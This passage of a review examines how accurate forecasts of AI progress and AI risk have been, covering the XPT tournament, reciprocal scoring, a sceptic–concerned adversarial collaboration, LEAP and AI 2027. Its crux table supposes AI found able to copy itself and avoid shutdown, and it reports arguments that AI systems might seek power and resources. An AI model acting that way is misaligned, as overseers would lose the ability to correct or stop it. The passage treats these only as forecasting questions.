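The Forecasting Research Institute concludes only that short-range accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-range estimates are more credible. When more XPT questions resolve in 2030, researchers will be able to see whether the people who were most accurate over three years are still the most accurate over eight. This would be the first direct test in this group of whether skill persists over longer horizons. Tetlock's work on nuclear proliferation suggests the ranking could change, because his experts' lead at ten and 25 years was barely visible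 at five.

### Paying people to predict each other

Tetlock and others had been looking for ways to reward careful long-range forecasts before the outcomes are known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed tournaments that would keep scoring people on near-term questions and also test other incentives for debates that otherwise stall. The main incentive is *reciprocal scoring*, which the institute also used in the XPT.

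*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward forecasters before the outcome is known. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Because the organiser needs only the other group's answers to score a prediction, the prizes can be awarded the same week, even for a question about the next century.

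People who try to guess each other's answers could all agree on an inaccurate one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, anyone who alone changed their answer would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a similar hope, that forecasters who all expect the others to aim for accuracy will naturally choose the most accurate answer.

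The argument assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. In the XPT, the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight after months of paid work.

Karger and his co-authors also give a more general model. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. The forecast f that suits this person best is

f = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

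If forecasters expect the others to be unbiased, their own estimate matches the one they expect from the others, and the forecast they report, f, is their honest opinion. But a forecaster might think the chance of a disaster is 5% and expect the others to say 1%. If they care three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they should report 2%. An ordinary accuracy score would reward this person for being right when everyone else was wrong, but reciprocal scoring rewards them for moving their forecast closer to what they expect the others to say.

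The model also assumes that each person's evidence is centred on the true answer, so that mistakes are independent and average out. If everyone relies on the same misleading evidence, the mistakes don't cancel. Suppose the true number of pandemic deaths will be 500 million, but both groups rely on the same records, which point to about 100 million. Because a reciprocal score measures only how far a person's answer is from the group's, someone who says 100 million gets close to a perfect score, and someone who works out the true figure finishes near the bottom.

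Karger and colleagues admit that the method isn't "knave-proof" and discuss four ways it can go wrong. Forecasters may adjust for biases they see in others, ignore information that only they have, put in little effort, or conspire with a friend in the other group. The paper suggests remedies for low effort and collusion, such as requiring visible contributions to the discussion and keeping team members anonymous. It recommends large teams to deal with private information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That chance is higher if the article is in a language that nobody on the team reads.

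Their answer on bias is weaker. They argue that nobody should expect forecasters with strong records to be biased, because those forecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. But the records come from short-range questions and simulations. Using them to justify trust in a forecast about the next century assumes that accuracy carries over to long-range questions. Reciprocal scoring was supposed to help people manage without knowing whether it does.

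### How well does reciprocal scoring work?

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they recruited people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. The 1,284 people who remained after exclusions were in three randomly assigned groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

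The table gives the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations relative to the average of the lottery group. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across all five values |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid for matching the panel made central forecasts about as accurate as those of people paid for accuracy (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the lottery group. The second column covers all five values that each person gave for a question, from one they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one with a 95% chance. People paid for accuracy did significantly better on this measure than people paid for matching the panel (p = 0.03), which is evidence against reciprocal scoring.

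That second measure is flawed, however, because it gives worse scores to forecasters who admit uncertainty. Karger and colleagues added up the squared distance between each of the five values and the outcome. In their example, someone forecasts a temperature with the values 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and it turns out to be 75, which gives a total of 1,125. Someone who claimed near-certainty by writing 80 five times would have scored 125. The group paid for matching the panel may therefore simply have given wider ranges.

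The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make ordinary people try harder. It provides little evidence about how the method works when the panel is wrong, because the superforecasters on the panel were the most accurate people in the study and the forecasts covered less than four weeks. Predicting the panel's answers therefore meant giving forecasts close to the truth. A harder test would use questions on which the panel later turned out to be badly mistaken, such as those on AI progress in the XPT.

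In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Karger and colleagues report that the forecasters converged, which the prizes rewarded, and that their recommendations look good in hindsight. The method suits this question because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt. For the same reason, even hindsight can't firmly establish how good the recommendations were.

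The XPT results are a reason to be cautious about treating reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, as a sign of good judgment. Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risks of catastrophe and extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2023 this seemed a reason to side with the less worried participants, but when the institute scored participants against real events two years later, accuracy was almost unrelated to worry. The earlier pattern may have arisen because most participants gave low estimates, so people who assumed that others thought as they did would predict others' forecasts well if their own estimates were low and badly if they were high.

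The best answer can also depend on which panel forecasters are paid to match. A forecaster paid by the XPT's organisers to match the superforecasters on extinction from AI could have earned a perfect score by saying 0.38%, while one paid to match the AI experts could have earned the same score by saying 3%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The institute's other approach was to ask people on both sides what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023 between eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people who put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the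 project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the participants in this group, who were mostly AI safety researchers.

This design addressed Alexander's complaint about the XPT. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on a single topic, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere. Pairs of opponents held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's position.

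During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without joining the project. Only one cited an argument about base rates, which concerned how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

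Each side listed the other's main arguments fairly well, so unfamiliarity with them probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, how many things would have to go wrong, and how little of the case for concern rested on observation. The concerned participants thought that AI systems with very different aims might all seek power and resources, and that competition would make companies careless. Some people still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and it's possible to list an argument without understanding it well.

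The groups agreed more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work, with medians of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned gave 40%. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

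### Questions that would change people's minds

Together, the two sides and the organisers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, near-term events that would change someone's estimate for 2100. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. They gave the chance that each event would happen, nearly always by 2030, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, using

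P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

For example, if someone puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of an event at 35% and the risk if that event happens at 28%, they must put the risk if it doesn't happen at 15.7%. An event is a good crux only if it is reasonably likely and would make a large difference to the risk estimate.

The table shows the median answers for some of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so they don't fit the formula exactly.

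| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk with / without it | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk with / without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Leading AI safety researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
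| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The first crux was one of the best for bringing the two sides together. It depended on an evaluation by METR or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in AI's abilities was often a poor crux, as the row on mathematics shows. Someone can be badly wrong about how quickly AI will improve and, by their own reasoning, have little need to revise their estimate of the risk of extinction.

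Some of the most informative cruxes concerned other people's opinions. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds, and the concerned participants would learn most if respected AI safety researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would signal new evidence. That is reasonable, but each side still relies on its own experts, and if those experts share a mistake, this approach has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring.

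The sceptics' low starting point limits how far they can expect any crux to move them. Someone with consistent beliefs who puts a risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

### What an outsider could learn

An outsider who hasn't taken a side can instead use the same questions to judge between the two. Morris points out that an event's outcome can't show which side is right if both gave it the same probability, as they did for many short-range questions in the XPT. The first crux in the table is more useful because the concerned participants gave it 25% and the sceptics 1%. Someone who initially thought the two sides equally likely to be right about it should give the concerned side a 96% chance of being right if the event happens, since the odds become 25 to 1. If it doesn't happen, the odds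 become 75 to 99 and the concerned side still has a 43% chance, so a "no" would be fairly weak evidence for the sceptics.

Even a "yes" would mainly show who understood the next few years of AI better. By their own median answers, the concerned participants would then put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics at 1%. They would still disagree about how such abilities could lead to a catastrophe, and whether people would stop it in time.

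Almost all of the cruxes have a deadline of 2030, so most of them can't resolve as "no" before then. Scoring only the ones that have already come true favors the side that gave higher probabilities, and the concerned participants did so for most of the events on the list. Early resolutions caused the same distortion in the Metaculus questions that Prieto examined.

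## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most forecasters since 2021 have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests of their abilities, and superforecasters have often expected the slowest progress. Forecasters did better on the wider effects of AI. Most thought it would have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026, and so far it hasn't had much. Nearly all the forecasts that can be scored so far had horizons of about three years or less, so this record doesn't show how well people can forecast AI progress decades ahead.

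### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Most scored forecasts about AI concern *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published benchmark forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the best system at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best system reached 50%, which they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the best system scored about 68%. Their forecast was slightly too high on a test of whether image-recognition systems could correctly identify deliberately altered pictures.

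Participants in the XPT made their forecasts between June and October 2022, so many could have known about the jump on MATH. They still underestimated how much AI would progress. The table, based on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
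| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four of these results happened, although the experts' forecasts implied that only about one would and the superforecasters' implied fewer than one. On one of the XPT questions that resolve in 2030, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

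### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed leading AI scientists about the future of their field, and 352 answered. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, although Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, jokes that they were the only people who predicted the AI revolution. By 2023 the median in a similar survey had moved to 2047. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 median was 24 years away, which fits that habit, but the 2016 median was 45 years away.

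Neither date can be scored yet, but a later survey asked about something that has since happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

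Someone with a median of 2054 may still have given 2026 a fair chance, so the median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been. If we assume that they thought a solution equally likely in each year until it came, a median 29 years away implies a chance of

1 − 0.5^(1.75/29) = 0.04

or about 4%, that it would come within the first 21 months.

### A survey about 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed people around the beginning of 2025 on where AI would stand at the end of that year. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the 421 responses with what happened. The respondents were especially likely to expect fast progress, since most came from the website's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

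| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
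| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The respondents had the advantage of forecasting only one year ahead, and many knew about o3, an OpenAI model that had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Some thought companies would hesitate to publish high Cybench scores because these might suggest that their systems were dangerous.

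The biggest error was on annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve and so rises quickly in a growing company. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have taken $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, so the old figure explains around two-fifths of the gap. The rest is because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, while many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times.

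The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The median forecasts therefore had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

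People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made slightly less accurate predictions about 2025 than other forecasters did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its authors later graded the story's numerical predictions, scoring each measure 1 if it moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 0.65. At that rate, something the story scheduled for a year after publication would take about 18 months.

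By mid-2025, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only about a fifth as much as AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion several months later than predicted, though its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo find that the length of coding tasks AI systems can manage grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace, measured against the curve they had meant to publish. The curve they did publish contained an error, and a strict scorer would use the figure measured against that curve, which is 0.66.

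The overall estimate also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within each type of prediction, which they consider the better method. A plain average of all the predictions gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. With more data by August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The authors gave themselves these marks, but Todd also considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It described the course of events the authors thought most likely, but their median forecast was later, so they already thought events would probably take longer. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

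In November the group decided that AI was speeding up research sooner than *AI 2027* had predicted. METR, which tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. The people best known for expecting fast progress had therefore also underestimated it.

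They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he thinks they are updating too quickly. He argues that METR's estimate concerns AI research and doesn't show that a system that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. If so, forecasters who raise their estimates because of METR's figure could go from underestimating AI progress to overestimating it.

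### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025, planning to survey the same people regularly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts include people who don't build AI. Of the 277 who took part in the second round, 97 worked at policy think tanks and 60 were economists, while 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry.

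| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Most panelists: below 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks completed with 80% success | Median expert: 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
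| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panelists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath line comes from Todd, a LEAP panelist, who forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and says this was higher than most panelists' forecasts. He forecast 97% for 2030, and the best system had almost reached that by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, and with more information, most of the LEAP panel expected a score below 40% at the end of 2026.

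The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. The median expert had forecast that score for five years later. Todd gives an even higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. But a reader of the institute's article pointed out that the 33% came from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three in total. With so few problems, the margin of error on the 33% is more than 20 percentage points either way. The experts' forecast was still too low, but it is uncertain by how much.

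METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It calls the result a "time horizon", which is unrelated to a forecast's horizon. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the longest task that any tested system could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, just short of the experts' median forecast for the end of the year, which was more than seven months away. Todd had predicted six hours by the same date and said in October that this seemed on track.

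These early results have the same bias as those on the Metaculus questions and the cruxes, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its date, but one that is too high can't. Todd published his comparison in October 2026, when many of the forecasts still had months or years to run, so it was bound to make people look more pessimistic than a full scoring will. The one forecast he thinks may prove too high is his own, of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026. The XPT results have less of this problem because most of them were about scores on fixed dates.

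### The odds of solving a Millennium Problem

In August and September 2025 LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed a lot, with a quarter giving at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

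People had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or 4% of a problem per year. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution within T years would be

1 − 0.96^T

which is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' first two answers are almost the same as these. Only the more doubtful panelists wrote about this base rate, so the others may have reached their numbers in some other way. But a forecast this close to the old human rate leaves hardly any room for AI to speed mathematics up.

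Panelists who gave low probabilities also argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the concepts that such a problem would need. Panelists who gave high probabilities cited the Olympiad gold medals and a statement by DeepMind's chief executive that his team was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes.

Some forecasts were low because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Several panelists thought this made an award by 2027 or even 2030 nearly impossible, however good the mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires a proof by an AI working independently, published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Such a question can stay open long after the problem is solved, so a forecaster who expected journal delays may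 have been right about the question without foreseeing what AI would do.

That excuse is less convincing for forecasts made just before the event. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. Todd had earlier given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". We remember Schmidt's forecast because it came true, so it doesn't show how reliable he is in general.

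### GDP, jobs and the promises of AI companies

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had any. The view that the economy would carry on much as before has therefore been right so far, but this doesn't test the same people's forecasts for 2035.

AI companies' leaders were more often too optimistic, but Todd thinks only slightly. His rule is that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Of five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026, it marks only one as correct, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. Among the misses, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said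 AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

The Ledger counts a claim that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near miss, so the two verdicts are compatible. The delays Todd describes are short in absolute terms, but they can be three times the leaders' stated horizon. At the same proportion, a ten-year promise might take 30 years.

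Some independent researchers had also thought that progress might be faster than it was. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably good arguments that AI systems might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. They could not do so by then, and although progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years, there were no very large jumps.

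### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he wasn't sure which trend to follow. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last or progress would slow to its old rate. He often chose a number halfway between what the two trends implied.

The panel's forecasts of task length suggest that others gave even more weight to the old rate. Greenblatt estimated that the task length METR measures had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. In April 2026 the panel started from 1.5 hours with 255 days left in the year. If the length doubles every d days, it should reach 1.5 × 2^(255/d) hours by the end of December.

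| Doubling time | Implied length at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run rate) | 3.5 hours |
| 135 days (2025 rate) | 5.6 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours |

The last row uses Kokotajlo's estimate from that spring, as reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, almost exactly what the long-run rate implies. The match could be a coincidence, because a median combines people who reason differently. Greenblatt's doubling times also describe METR's main measure, the task length at 50% success, and the length at 80% may not grow at the same speed. Still, by April 2026 the faster trend had lasted for more than a year, and the median forecasts barely reflected it.

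Todd's other mistake was to think about benchmark scores in straight lines. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. A move from 2% to 4% may then represent as much progress as a move from 10% to 20%. One common version of the curve assumes that, for a score s, the quantity

ln(s/(1 − s))

rises by the same amount every month. FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The best score was 41% at the end of 2025, and a forecaster could have extended the previous year's trend for nine months in four ways.

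| Starting score at the end of 2024 | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (with o3) | 53% | 55% |

The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. The S-shaped curve comes close if the forecaster starts from 2%, but it hardly helps if they start from 24%. Linear thinking therefore explains at most part of the error, and whether to count o3's jump as part of the trend mattered just as much. Linear thinking doesn't explain the errors on revenue, because revenue has no 100% ceiling.

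Forecasters might also have given too much weight to the possibility that little would change, as the answers on the Millennium Problems suggest. But this doesn't explain forecasting errors in general. Participants in the XPT expected too much change in climate technology, and a rule that predicted no change beat the typical participant across the tournament. Superforecasters who had trusted that rule more would have improved their overall scores but done even worse on AI. The AI Digest's respondents did expect change, predicting that revenue would more than triple, but it nearly quintupled.

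### One surprise or many?

The many failures on Todd's list are not independent. The same few AI models produced the high scores in mathematics and programming, and the companies that sell those models earned the revenue. Anyone who underestimated the models would have been wrong about all the items on the list.

In the XPT, experts gave each of the four AI results a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and someone who began undecided between the groups should end up favouring the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If a single advance in language models produced all four, they count as roughly one question, and the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

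Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He also reports that some experts don't think there is anything to explain, and there are good arguments for their view. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should sometimes see a 5% event happen, and when many questions depend on one trend, a single piece of bad luck can make dozens of forecasts wrong. We also pay attention to AI because it has been surprising. If forecasters follow 50 fields, and each has a 1% chance of surprising them three times in a row in the same direction, there is a 39% chance that at least one will do so, even if nobody has made a mistake.

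This answer is not sufficient, because the forecasts were too low in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, and each time the forecasters could have known about the earlier errors. Calibrated forecasters would have been as likely to overcorrect as to fall short again. The best evidence that forecasters can correct is AI Digest's 2025 survey, whose benchmark forecasts were roughly right on average. There were perhaps three separate surprises and one partial exception, so bad luck remains possible, but the panel's return to a slower trend in April 2026 looks more like an avoidable mistake.

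### How the panel changed its mind

LEAP surveys the same people more than once, so it can show whether they learn from such results. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers, including those of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for these experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for these superforecasters, while the public's answers barely changed.

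The superforecasters, initially the more sceptical group, closed more than half of the gap in nine months. But about three-quarters of individual participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that.

In the same round the panel gave dates for AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047. These are strictly forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which might be later than its arrival. Such forecasts are easy to misreport, and the institute had to correct its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that it had misdescribed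 one.

The panel gave these answers months before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution, so its views may have changed since. It also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success, which will be easier to check. The median expert said by 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037. If Todd is right that the best systems will manage six-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and task length keeps doubling every 135 days, they will reach eight hours around the start of March 2027.

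## How should this record bear on claims about transformative technology?

A government that has to decide this year how to regulate AI can't wait to see whether LEAP's forecasts about 2050 are right, let alone the XPT's about 2100. Writers disagree about whether it should defer to superforecasters, defer to AI experts, extend trends or apply historical base rates, and some think nobody should put numbers on such distant events. The disagreement matters most for *transformative* technology, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, because such technology has few precedents.

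### Deferring to tested forecasters

After the XPT's results came out, a participant in the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argued that everyone should revise their estimates of the risk from AI, because Tetlock had shown that superforecasters predict better than experts, and the superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than the experts did. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, also prefer the superforecasters' figures, although they would rather policymakers used neither group's. They add that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief.

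Another participant replied that the main study behind the superforecasters' reputation for beating experts combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. It pooled the amateur forecasters' answers with the Good Judgment Project's algorithm, but took the experts' answers from a thinly traded prediction market. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Since a good pooling algorithm can greatly improve a group's accuracy, part of the superforecasters' apparent advantage may have come from the algorithm. Superforecasters and experts also tied on the XPT's short-range questions, which supports this explanation.

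Someone who defers to tested forecasters must also decide which ones to follow. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more technological change from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Metaculus crowd also gave a higher chance of a global catastrophe than the superforecasters did, at 30% in summer 2022 compared with the superforecasters' 9%.

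Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and considered whether the XPT should change his mind. He thinks people who reject expert opinion on vaccines or the moon landings should defer to it, so exempting himself would be hypocritical. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, still far above 5%, the highest figure he thought the tournament could justify. He did not go lower because Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, had described the sceptics' arguments, and Alexander found them poor. It is legitimate to discount a forecast for bad reasoning, but Alexander relied heavily on the account of one participant who shared his concerns.

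A market price would be no better guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone avoid that problem, but the wording of the question can make them misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. They agree with that estimate but think it means little for policy, because the question measures intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

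### Giving AI experts more weight

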